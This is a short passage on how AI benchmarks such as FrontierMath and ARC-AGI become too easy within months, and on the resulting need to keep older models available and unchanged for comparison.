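A test can also become too easy for new models within months. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Fable 5 later scored 88% on a revised version of that tier, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, about a year after ARC-AGI-3.

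A test that outsiders write for a single comparison avoids part of this problem, because its tasks only have to stay secret until the models have answered them. But next year's testers will need new tasks, and to measure progress they will have to run this year's model on them too. Developers would therefore have to keep old models available and unchanged after most customers have stopped using them.
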